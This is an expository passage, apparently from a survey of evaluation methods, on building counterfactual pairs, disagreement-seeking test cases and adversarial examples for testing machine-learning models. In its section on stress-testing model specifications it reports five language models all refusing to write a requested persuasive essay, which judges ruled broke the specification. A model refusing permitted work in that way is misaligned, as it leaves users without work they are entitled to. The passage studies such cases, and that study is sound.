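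| DROP: questions that need arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: questions that need pronouns resolved | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: how long, how often, in what order? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The clearest example of what a pair can reveal comes from the grammar dataset, UD English, which has 150 pairs. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser tested on these pairs scores 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar. Judging from the percentages, it got 97 of the original sentences and 69 of the edited ones right, but both right in only 26 pairs, which leaves 114 pairs where it got exactly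 one right. We would expect this result from a parser that favors one attachment based on "demanded talks with" and ignores the words that follow.

Each answer depends on the editor's judgement, so Gardner and colleagues tested it. For four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original cases and an edited version of each. Their scores barely changed on film reviews (94.3% to 93.9%) or PERSPECTRUM (91.5% to 90.3%), and fell by 3 points on ROPES. On Quoref they fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so some of the model's 15-point drop there may come from edited cases being harder or less clear than the originals.

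Expert editing is slow but feasible. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours. The grammar pairs took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allow the edit and the editor then has to redo part of the grammatical analysis. The main weakness is that experts make only the edits they think of, so a shortcut that nobody suspected may still work on all the edited examples.

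### Crowd workers

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, edit film reviews to change a favourable verdict to an unfavourable one or vice versa. The intended answer is therefore set before the edit, and the revised text has to be checked against it. This is reasonable for film reviews, since any fluent reader can tell whether a reviewer liked the film, and a second reader can confirm it. It would work less well for deciding which word a prepositional phrase modifies. Gardner and colleagues advise against using crowd workers, arguing that the phenomena a dataset is meant to test are hard to explain to people outside the field.

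Experts revised the same reviews. In one, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick by the end" to "quite happy", but left in a remark that the newspaper had panned the film. A model that relies on negative phrases will still find one in the favourable version. In another review, "rich" became "low budgeted", which changes a claim about the production as well as the verdict. Experts' edits can also make unintended changes, because a reviewer's opinion is spread over many words and several of them have to change. Three experts spent about 70 hours writing and checking revisions of 588 reviews, or about seven minutes per review, which makes crowdsourcing the work attractive.

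### Programs that compute both answers

A program can make label-changing edits safely when the answer follows from the data by a known calculation. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, used such edits to test whether language models answer questions about a table from its contents or from what they learned in training. Both sources give the same answer if the table lists Paris as the capital of France, but different answers if it lists another city.

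Wang and Liu started from a real database of football transfers and made a second copy with altered facts, including countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums, and players' citizenship, height and dates of birth. For names and categories, their program swapped existing values between rows, so each altered cell still holds a valid entry of the right type. It changed linked fields together, such as a country's name and its code, and did not change the records of transfers and matches. GPT-5.5 drafted the question templates and the researchers reviewed them, but a program computed every answer from the copy the model would see. The prompt instructs the model to use only the tables and does not reveal which copy it has.

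The benchmark has 214 matched pairs of questions at three levels. At the first, the model reads one row of one table. At the second, it follows links between tables, for example from a player to the player's country of citizenship and then to its capital. At the third, it must first work out which rows matter, for instance by finding a player's last transfer before a given date. For five of the ten models, the table shows the gap at each level, which is the percentage points of accuracy lost on the altered database (a minus sign marks a gain). The last column shows how well each model did on the hardest questions before the alteration.

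| Model | Gap at level 1 | Gap at level 2 | Gap at level 3 | Original accuracy at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −1.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6 | 20.3 | 10.8 | 66.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | −1.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.7 | 43.0 | 9.5 | 40.5% |

GPT-5.4-Mini's gap grew from 0 points at the first level to 10.13 at the second and 18.92 at the third, where it amounts to 14 questions out of 74. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar facts as the reasoning gets harder. But GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose gap grew at both steps, and for six of the others the gap was widest at the second level. Wang and Liu explain that weaker models already do badly on the hardest original questions, so their scores have less room to fall. That may be right, but the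 pattern is still much clearer between the first two levels than between the last two.

The gap also doesn't prove that the model is recalling facts. It might fail on an unfamiliar combination of facts without retrieving the real one. If it is recalling, its wrong answers should match the original database, and it should be able to give those answers without the table. Wang and Liu plan to check both. So far they have read the explanations that models gave when their answers changed, and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge.

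Once the program exists, generating more pairs takes little extra work, and the recorded answers are as reliable as the code. The questions can still be ambiguous. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made its one error on the original first-level questions because it took a question to be about whether the literal word "confederation" appeared in the table. Grading also introduces some uncertainty. The models reply in free text with a short explanation, and another language model, GPT-4o, judges both the answer and the explanation, using instructions that the researchers had to revise several times.

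### Image generators, and edits that change more than intended

No program can compute what a photograph shows, so a builder who generates images has to take the label from the prompt. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Dataset Interfaces* of how this can mislead. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of "a plate in the grass", labeled them "plate", and showed them to a classifier trained on ImageNet. It recognized only 2% of them as plates, so grass appears to reduce the classifier's accuracy severely.

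The plates in ImageNet, however, usually have food on them, and the generator's plates were almost all empty. When Vendrow and colleagues used a generator tailored to ImageNet, the classifier correctly identified 90% of ordinary plates, 75% of plates in the grass and 6% of empty plates. Most of the apparent effect of grass therefore came from missing food. Some real photographs of plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, supported this reading.

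The tailoring adds words to the generator's vocabulary. For each ImageNet class, a search finds a vector that acts as a new word and makes prompts containing it reproduce that class's training images as closely as possible. The generator's weights stay fixed. When the new word for the plate class fills the gap in "a photo of a ... in the grass", the generator produces plates like ImageNet's, including the food on them. The search takes 3,000 optimization steps for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, but afterwards a new background requires only a new prompt.

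Some generated images lack the object or the background, so Vendrow and colleagues filtered them with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. About 93% of the images with no special background passed, compared with 80% of those in grass and 60% of those in water. Crowd workers then marked which images in grids of 48 showed the object, or the background, and they marked a larger share after filtering. When fewer than five images of a class passed the filter for a background, Vendrow and colleagues left that class out of the background's score, so the test tends to omit the combinations that are hardest to generate.

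Three precautions protect against edits that change too much. The builder can compare edited images with unedited ones from the same generator, instead of with the original photographs, so that the generator's peculiarities affect both sides. The builder can also test a suspected side effect by making it a separate edit, as with the empty plates, and can check a surprising result against a few real cases before anyone acts on it. The same precautions help with text, where an edit's length or wording can reveal the edit, as in Luo and colleagues' logic puzzles.

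The plates are not strictly pairs, because the plate in the grass is not the plate on the table with only its surroundings changed. We can therefore compare the classifier's average results in the two settings, but we can't count how many individual plates it got right in both.

### Edits written by language models

A language model can cheaply edit text on any subject and supply the new answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to check its work, based on an experiment with seven models. In one version, a model read a person's age and education and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers then asked the model to edit the description so that its prediction would flip. They gave the edited description to the same model in a new conversation and counted the edit as valid if the prediction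 flipped.

With no instruction about the size of the edit, an average of 97.14% of edits were valid across the seven models. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, validity fell to 36.30%, with wide differences between models. They had already collected each model's predictions for all 1,920 combinations of age and education, which showed that the failed edits were typically too small to change the prediction. Inconsistent predictions explain little of this. When the researchers reworded the prediction task 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording.

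When the prompt gave no instruction about the size of the edit, the edits were often too large instead. In a similar task on house prices, the model o3 had to change descriptions of cheaper houses so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of these cases it chose the largest house the task allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an edit flips the prediction but shows almost nothing about which feature mattered.

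"Valid" here is judged against the model's own prediction, not the truth, so 36.30% is not an estimate of how often model-written benchmark edits have the right answer. But a benchmark builder also wants a small change that is sure to alter the answer, and these models seldom produced one even when the answer was their own. Asking for small edits produces many that leave the answer unchanged, while edits of unrestricted size change far too much. Mayne and colleagues could detect the failures by asking the model again, but a benchmark builder needs a solver program or a person to check a true answer.

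*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CF-World, a benchmark that tests whether image generators can draw scenes under altered laws of nature or society. Gemini-3-Pro drafted 3,000 groups of three prompts from textbook principles. In a group on gravity, the first prompt might ask for an apple falling from a tree under ordinary laws. The second would state that gravity pulls upwards and that the apple rises, and the third would state only the altered law, so that the image generator has to work out where the apple goes. Five of the authors reviewed the groups and kept the 1,092 (36.4%) that at least two of them approved. Most of the rejected groups had an outcome that a picture couldn't show clearly, or a flaw in the reasoning from law to outcome.

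All 14 image generators did worse under altered laws. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL as judge, Nano Banana Pro scored 0.95 on ordinary prompts, 0.67 when the prompt described the altered outcome, and 0.59 when the model had to work out the outcome itself. FLUX.2-dev, an open model, scored 0.81, 0.42 and 0.26. Part of the first drop comes from a scoring rule. If a model's ordinary picture for a scenario scores below 0.5, its two altered pictures count as zero, however good they are. A model that fails this threshold in one scenario out of five therefore can't score above 0.8 on altered laws. The rule prevents credit for lucky successes, but it makes the first drop hard to interpret. The drop from the second score to the third is easier to interpret, because the rule sets the same scenarios to zero in both.

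The automatic judges were also less reliable on the altered scenes. Two people who graded 1,000 images agreed closely (a weighted κ of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The two automatic judges' agreement with them was 0.71 and 0.76 overall, but between 0.58 and 0.70 on the altered scenes. One judge, Gemini-3-Pro, had also drafted the scenarios and written the grading questions. It's reassuring that Qwen3-VL, which wasn't used for the drafting, ranked the models in much the same order.

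### Answers that experts dispute

A wrong or disputable answer distorts scores more in a pair than in an ordinary test, because a model must match both recorded answers to get credit for the pair. If 5% of recorded answers are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model will be marked wrong on 5% of single cases and nearly 10% of pairs (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975).

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the person who made the edit answer both cases. For the PERSPECTRUM contrast sets, one person negated each claim and two others decided whether the accompanying argument now supported it. When the people answering disagree, the builder can drop the pair or narrow the premise until only one answer is left. For example, a question about upward gravity is easier to settle if it asks only which way a dropped ball moves, because the answer then doesn't depend on whether the air stays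 in place.

Some questions are no longer worth asking once they are narrowed. Nobody can say for certain what the world would be like if smartphones had never caught on, yet some answers are clearly better than others. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 such questions. They gathered 611 candidates from websites where people discuss such topics and kept 36.0%, many only after revision. That is almost the same share as for CF-World, although people wrote the original questions for WhatIfBench. The criteria differ, but low yields evidently aren't limited to questions drafted by a language model.

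In place of a correct answer, each question has a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain, such as faithfulness to the premise, the main mechanisms, and some acknowledgement of uncertainty. GPT-5.4 acts as judge and produces two scores out of 100:

- For the *process* score, it breaks the answer into claims, extracts the causal links between them, and counts the share of links that the text of the answer explicitly supports.
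- For the *rubric* score, it gives each item on the rubric between 1 and 10 points.

The final score is the average of the two. Of six leading models, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest with 51.99. A second judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked the six in the same order. The final scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human graders, while the human graders' scores correlated at 0.94 with each other.

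A rubric might award points to a fluent answer with no content. To test this, Wang and colleagues submitted answers that merely restated the question. These scored 2.05 on process and 10.04 on the rubric, for a final score of 6.04. Since every rubric item scores at least 1 out of 10, the lowest possible rubric score is 10 and the lowest possible final score is 5, so the restatements scored only about one point above the minimum. Length also had little effect, as GPT-5.5 scored between 64.62 and 65.58 whether the researchers asked for long answers, short ones, or neither.

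These checks show that an empty answer gets no credit, but they don't show that a wrong answer gets little. The process score depends on whether the answer states its causal links clearly, not on whether the links are true, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An answer that clearly describes a false mechanism could therefore score well. A more demanding check would reverse one mechanism in a good answer and measure how far the score falls, using a label-changing edit to test the judge. The questions also have no matched versions with a different premise, so the scores can't show whether a model's answer would change with the premise.

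### Certain answers or realistic cases

Builders tend to be surest of the correct answers in the least realistic cases, such as logic puzzles and data simulated from known equations. Film reviews and photographs are closer to real use, but their correct answers depend on somebody's judgement. Simulated images fall in between. With a three-dimensional model of a plate, a program can change only the background, but someone has to scan the plate first, and the result often doesn't look like a photograph.

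Simplifying a case can also remove what the builder wanted to test. Lei and colleagues followed up CF-World with 198 prompts in which simple symbols obey ordinary or altered rules, such as gravity that pulls to the left. FLUX.2-dev, whose score had halved on CF-World's realistic scenes, got 0.53 under ordinary rules and 0.52 under altered ones. Qwen-Image got 0.40 under both. The results don't show which of two explanations is right. The models may be poor at following any rule, so that altering it makes little difference, or the symbols may not call up familiar images as an apple tree does, so that the models had nothing to fall back on.

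Another experiment gives some support to the second interpretation. Lei and colleagues kept the realistic scenes but replaced the names of key objects and attributes with descriptions, to weaken the association with familiar pictures. All ten models they tested scored higher, but only by 0.01 to 0.09, so familiar names seem to account for a small part of the difficulty.

The most practical compromise is to start from real material and change only the part whose consequences a program can compute, as Wang and Liu did with the football database. The players, clubs and transfers are real, the questions resemble ones people might ask, and the answers are still certain. Where a program can't compute the consequences, the builder can generate most of the cases and use a small set of real ones as a check, as with the photographs of plates.

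Even then, the answer may be certain only because of the instructions. Wang and Liu tell the model to use only the tables, so a model that gives the true capital of France is wrong by definition. Someone who asked the same question at work, without that instruction, might want to know that the table is wrong. A benchmark builder who wants to draw conclusions about that situation would need a different prompt and have to decide again which answer is correct.

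## Generating cases on which rival models disagree

Editors who write pairs by hand test only for the shortcuts that somebody thought of. Another way to find revealing cases is to take two models that both do well on held-out data and search for inputs on which they disagree. If one model classifies an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, at least one of them is wrong. Both may be wrong, for instance if people see no digit in the image. The builder needs the right answers only after the search, for the cases it turns up.

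The builder can use existing models as rivals or train one for the purpose. With language models, it is often easier to generate many requests and keep those on which the models disagree.

### Images that two classifiers read differently

*Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) compares image classifiers to find which ones recognise things most like people do. Ordinary test images don't help much, because accurate classifiers mostly agree with people and with one another. The researchers therefore generated "controversial stimuli", images on which two classifiers clearly disagree.

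Suppose they want an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B reads as a 3. Let p_A(7) be the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7, and so on for the other digit and the other model. The image's score is

score = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

The score is high only when all four terms are high. If A gives the 7 a probability of 0.9 and the 3 a probability of 0.05, while B gives the 7 0.1 and the 3 0.8, the score is 0.8. If B gives the same probabilities as A, the score falls to 0.05. These models assign each digit's probability separately, so without the second and fourth terms, the score could be high even when a model gave both digits a high probability.

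The search then goes as follows:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, and change the pixels in the direction that raises it.
3. Repeat until the score stops rising. If it ends below 0.85, start again from new noise, up to a limit of five attempts.
4. Keep the image if its score is at least 0.75.
5. Show the images to people and compare their answers with the models' answers.

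The first experiment used nine models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of the 36 pairs of models, the search tried to produce 90 images, one for every ordered combination of two different digits. Thirty people then rated 720 of the images, along with 100 ordinary ones from MNIST. For each digit, they estimated the probability that it was present, and they could rate several digits highly or none. A model's score was the average correlation between its ratings and each person's.

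The results depended heavily on whether the models were discriminative or generative. A discriminative model learns only to map images to labels, while a generative model learns what the images in each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a new image. When the search used two ordinary discriminative models, it usually produced patterns that meant nothing to people, which counts against both models. When it paired a discriminative model with a generative one, it almost always produced a recognisable digit, and people's judgments matched the generative model's classification. Analysis by Synthesis, a deep generative model, best predicted people's ratings overall.

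On the ordinary MNIST images alone, the discriminative models predicted people's ratings better than the generative ones, so a held-out test would have ranked the wrong models higher. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did, so the experiment ranks the nine models but doesn't show that any of them recognises digits as people do.

Training only on images of digits does not fully explain the discriminative models' errors. Golan and colleagues included a model that was also trained on a varied set of non-digit images, and it still classified the meaningless patterns as digits.

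They repeated the experiment with seven models and 60 people on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The best model overall was a hybrid, trained both to classify images and to model what they look like. However, it did not significantly outperform two models trained on deliberately misleading images when tested on the controversial images alone, and another model did best on the ordinary photographs.

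People's answers here also depended on the instructions. In pilots, a few participants reported no object in any of the artificial images. The researchers therefore told everyone that each image contained hints of at least one object, and offered a bonus for spotting the difficult ones. Under these instructions, a model that correctly finds nothing in a meaningless pattern could score lower.

### Disagreement as a substitute for the true label

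An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. Searching for one requires the correct answer for every altered version, and asking a person each time is rarely practical. Builders usually assume instead that the correct answer stays the same if the pixels change by less than some small amount.

A larger change may turn the image into a different digit, in which case the model is right to change its answer. Restricting the search to small changes avoids this problem but misses other failures. A model can keep its answer under every small change to a real digit and still classify meaningless patterns as digits. A search for disagreement can consider any image, because people only have to judge the finished image.

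Any image on which two models disagree is an adversarial example for at least one of them, but an adversarial example can also mislead both models in the same way.

### Designing a whole set of test cases

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, applied the idea to a judgement of degree, namely how different two faces look. They compared six neural networks with the same architecture but different training. One was trained to identify people, another to classify objects, and a third to do inverse rendering, which means recovering the settings that a graphics program used to draw a face from the resulting image.

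To design a set of faces, they pretended in turn that each network was the correct model of human judgement, and calculated

advantage = (fit of a second copy of that network) − (fit of the best rival network)

where "fit" is how well a network predicts the judgements of the supposedly correct one. They then adjusted the faces to increase this advantage across all six networks, giving most weight to cases where a rival predicted better than the copy. The second copy had different starting weights, which helps to keep the faces from merely picking up differences due to the random seed.

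Three groups of 30 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. The first group saw random pairs, and the second saw pairs that evenly covered the range from identical to very different. No network predicted people's judgements of either set significantly better than all the others. The third group saw the optimised pairs, and the inverse-rendering network predicted their judgements better than the other five networks did. A second optimised set gave the same result.

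The evenly spaced pairs had looked like a good test. People judged them very consistently, and all six networks scored close to the highest value that the remaining differences between people allow. A study that tested just one network on them could have reported a success.

The winner's result calls for caution because that network was trained on images from the same graphics program that generated the test faces. The optimised set is also designed to magnify differences between the networks, so Golan and colleagues use its scores only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of their quality.

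### Training a rival to disagree

Existing models may all have learned the same rule, so Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman instead train a rival model to make counterfactual predictions that differ from those of the model being tested.

They first train a model in the usual way. Call its parameters θ₁ and let L(θ₁) be its loss, which measures how badly it fits the observed data. They then train a second model of the same form to

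maximise D(θ₁, θ₂) subject to L(θ₂) = L(θ₁)

where D is the average squared difference between the two models' counterfactual answers. Given the shift model from the opening section, this search ought to find something like the mirror model.

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to combine D and L in a single loss. This proved unstable, because disagreement can grow without limit and overwhelm the fit. Instead, they set a target disagreement d and minimised

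L(θ₂) + (D(θ₁, θ₂) − d)²

repeating the training for a range of targets. The result is a curve that shows how well a rival can fit the data at each level of disagreement. If the fit gets worse as soon as the rival disagrees at all, the search has found no real rival. If the fit holds up to a certain level, the first model's answers could be wrong by that much, and the data would not reveal it.

To make the level easier to interpret, they scale D so that 1 is the average squared difference between observed and counterfactual outcomes. A system that always answered "nothing would have changed" would therefore have an error of about 1.

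They tried the method on two simulated processes. In the first, the brightness of a handwritten digit depends on its thickness and a single noise variable, in a way that meets the conditions of their identifiability theorem. The rival model's fit began to worsen as soon as they encouraged it to disagree with the first model, as the theorem implies. In the second process, a randomly initialised neural network turns two noise variables into a two-part outcome. There the rival fitted the data well until the disagreement reached about 1. If the rival were the true process, the first model's answers would be about as inaccurate, on average, as always answering that nothing would have changed.

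The method estimates the size of the ambiguity without true counterfactual answers. If the possible error is too large, a practitioner can add an assumption about the process and run the search again. The result, which Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman describe as a worst-case error, is more safely read as a lower bound on the worst case, because training may fail to find the most distant rival and the search considers only rivals of the same form as the first model.

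### Training many rivals at once

A single rival model cannot represent every rule that fits the data. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train a set of models that rely on different features. They test the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten 0 or 1, a 0 or 1 from a house number, a pullover or a coat, and a car or a truck. In the training data, all four pictures agree with the label, so a model could rely on any of them. In each of the four test sets, only one picture still predicts the label, and the other three are random.

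Ordinary training produced models that relied only on the handwritten digit. Retraining with new random seeds would not have helped much, because these networks strongly tend to learn the simplest cue. Teney and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the training.

The first penalty compares the models' input gradients, which measure how each model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. For each pair of models, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles and the models respond to unrelated changes. With this penalty alone, the models tended to reduce it trivially, by relying on different isolated pixels. The second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that natural images don't show, such as a change in one pixel but not its neighbours. After this training, the researchers dropped the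 penalties and fine-tuned each model on the pixels to which it was more sensitive than any other model in the set.

The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set. The last column shows the accuracy the same network can reach when it trains on data where only that picture predicts the label.

| Picture that still predicts the label | Ordinary training | Eight models with penalties and fine-tuning | Training on that picture's cue alone |
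|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| House number | 50% | 91% | 92% |
| Pullover or coat | 50% | 81% | 81% |
| Car or truck | 50% | 67% | 69% |

Not all of these models are strictly rivals. The rule "go by the vehicle" fits the collages perfectly, but this small network is poor at telling cars from trucks, so a model that relied on the vehicle alone would also score worse than the digit model on ordinary held-out collages.

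The medical dataset Camelyon17 gave a more realistic test. It contains microscope images of tissue, labelled as tumour or normal, and its test images come from different hospitals than its training images. Teney and colleagues took a network that others had trained on this data and retrained only its final classifier. With ordinary training, accuracy at the new hospitals was 68.4% and barely varied with the random seed. With 12 penalised models, accuracy spread both above and below that figure, and the best model in each run averaged 81.6%. The data therefore allowed a wider range of classifiers than the small variation between seeds might suggest.

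Accuracy at the training hospitals did not predict which model would be best elsewhere, so the 81.6% assumes that someone chooses the best model using labels from the new hospitals. Teney and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 labelled images from those hospitals would be enough to rank the models almost perfectly. A benchmark builder might need even fewer if an expert labels the images on which the models disagree. Teney and colleagues also suggest using the number of models that train successfully under the penalties to measure underspecification, but they have not yet validated this.

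### Eliminating rivals by experiment

With several rival models, the builder has to decide which test to run first. In *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*, Eslami (2026) works out how to choose for causal models, where the tests are interventions.

The simplest example has two variables, X and Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of ρ between them. In one model X causes Y, and in the other Y causes X:

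X → Y: Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

Y → X: X = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

With Gaussian noise, the two models produce exactly the same distribution of observations. But suppose an experimenter sets X to some value a. If X causes Y, then Y will have mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ². If Y causes X, then Y will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1, because changing an effect does nothing to its cause. When ρ = 0.6 and a = 3, the predicted means are 1.8 and 0, so repeating this one intervention a few times settles the direction. (No such experiment can separate the shift and mirror models.)

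A stronger intervention makes the difference easier to see, but it may be expensive or unsafe. If an intervention of strength a carries a penalty of λa², the difference in means minus the penalty is greatest at a = |ρ|/(2λ), or at the largest permitted value if that is smaller. With ρ = 0.6 and λ = 0.2, the best choice is a = 1.5.

With more than two models, the experimenter can't choose the intervention that would best expose the false ones, because that would require knowing the true result in advance. Eslami's procedure uses disagreement among the remaining candidates instead:

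1. For each permitted intervention, find the largest difference between any two candidates' predictions and subtract the cost.
2. Carry out the intervention with the highest value.
3. Discard the candidates whose predictions do not match the result, and repeat with the rest.

If every experiment halves the list of candidates, ten experiments are enough for a thousand candidates, whereas removing one at a time could take 999. Eslami proves a logarithmic bound on the number of experiments, assuming that some intervention always divides the remaining candidates into two clearly separated groups of comparable size.

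The assumption guarantees that such an intervention exists, but not that the procedure will choose it. The largest disagreement between any two candidates may come from an intervention on which one model's predictions differ wildly from all the others', and carrying it out may remove only that model. It would be safer to also consider how evenly each intervention divides the list.

A small simulation without noise used four variables in a chain. Each of the three links could point either way, which gave eight candidates. The procedure needed 1.50 experiments on average and never more than two, while choosing interventions at random took 2.24 on average. Eslami reports that the theorem predicts the maximum of two exactly, but that calculation requires two groups that each hold at most a quarter of the candidates, which is impossible. The best the theorem can guarantee here is three. The procedure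 did better because its first experiment, on one of the two inner variables, sorts the eight candidates into six groups of at most two. Half the candidates then need no further experiment, and the other half need one more.

### Scenarios on which language models diverge

Disagreements are harder to find between language models than between image models, because text can't be adjusted pixel by pixel and it is harder to tell when two prose answers conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, instead generated scenarios in bulk to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

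Zhang and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write a request for each pair that forces a trade-off between them. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote variants in which the user leans towards one value or the other. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, including 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

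Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. To measure disagreement, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then placed all twelve answers on both scales. The disagreement score is the larger of the two scales' standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off at 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

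They then checked the five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification. An answer failed if most of the three language models used as judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
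| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five models failed about five times as often on scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as on random scenarios. The failure rate was 0.7% on the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7%, more than 13 times as high, on those with the most.

The rise in the middle column is expected, since five widely differing answers cannot all fit a specification that allows only a narrow range. The last column is more informative. Very different answers cover more of the possible responses, so at least one of the five should be acceptable if the specification is clear. When all five fail, Zhang and colleagues suspect a problem in the specification, and in some cases they found that it contradicts itself. For example, when a request has both a harmful and a legitimate use, the instruction to assume good intentions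 can conflict with the safety rules, so a model breaks one of them whether it helps or refuses.

In other scenarios, the models disagreed but all of them passed. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but some suggested safer alternatives and others did not. The specification does not rank these responses. The reasoning used for the digits does not apply here, because disagreement shows that one of two models is wrong only if the standard allows just one of their answers. Disagreement between language models may therefore result from a faulty model, a contradictory standard or a standard that leaves the choice open, and someone has to read the scenario to find out which.

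Disagreement among the judges adds some uncertainty. Any two judges agreed on 68–77% of answers, and overall agreement was moderate (κ = 0.42). In the scenarios with the most disagreement among models, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough, so the exact rates depend a good deal on how the votes are counted. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the judges' differences to unclear wording in the specification, which would support their main conclusion.

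### Shared errors and failed searches

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence of their accuracy than disagreement is of their error. Suppose two models disagree on 6% of a random sample of cases, each of which has one correct answer. At least one model is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 3%. But if they never disagree, they could both always be right or both always be wrong.

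Models that rely on the same shortcut are especially likely to make the same errors. The networks trained on the collages in the ordinary way all relied on the handwritten digit. If the digit conflicted with the other three pictures, these networks would all follow the digit, so a search for disagreement among them would miss the collages that expose the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues found a possible example among the language models. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges ruled that this broke the specification's instruction to present any point of view. Filtering for disagreement would have discarded this scenario, but the researchers also had the judges check scenarios on which the models agreed.

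Any builder can take the same precaution by finding the correct answers for a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. If 300 such cases contain no error, the builder can be 95% confident that the models are wrong on fewer than about 1% of the cases where they agree. Including rivals that differ in more than their random seed also helps. Golan and colleagues chose their nine digit classifiers from five families for this reason, and the penalties on input gradients create similar variety among models that would otherwise be alike. Counterfactual pairs with known answers need no rival model, so they can catch an error that every available model shares, provided someone thinks of the edit that exposes it.

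When a search finds no disagreement, the two models may agree everywhere, or the search may have stopped too early. For some combinations of digits and models, the search for controversial images never reached the required score. The search method causes at least some failures of this kind, because a slower way of estimating the gradient got stuck less often than the standard one on the same digit classifiers.

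The builder can test how much a failed search means by first running the search where a rival is known to exist. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's second experiment does this on a kind of process they had already proved to have rivals. Before recruitment, the face study ran a similar check on simulated participants who judged faces exactly as one of the networks did, to see how often the analysis picked out the right network. If a search misses planted rivals, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. Even a search that finds every planted rival covers only the kinds of model and input it was set up to explore.

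Ordinary confidence intervals are also invalid when a builder keeps adjusting the test towards suspected failures and stops when the result looks convincing, because they assume that the sample size and the choice of cases don't depend on the results. Eslami recommends reserving some interventions for a final check and keeping them out of the search. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which deals with experiments on the internal workings of neural networks, offers confidence intervals that remain valid when the evaluator monitors the results and chooses new interventions along the way. To use them, the evaluator must first state which inputs and interventions the reported average is supposed to cover.

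## Generating cases against a single model

Searching for disagreement takes at least two capable models. A builder with only one model to examine has to search for its errors instead, and needs another way to establish the right answer to each case. People can write questions that fool the model, or a program can filter an existing dataset for cases that are hard for the model. A newer method is to guess which feature the model relies on, then test the guess by editing that feature.

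### People writing questions that fool the model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid online workers to write cases for natural language inference, the task on which BERT had learned the word-overlap shortcut. A writer received a passage and a target answer ("definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither) and wrote a statement to match that answer. The model then judged the statement, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each answer. If the model chose the target answer, the writer could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

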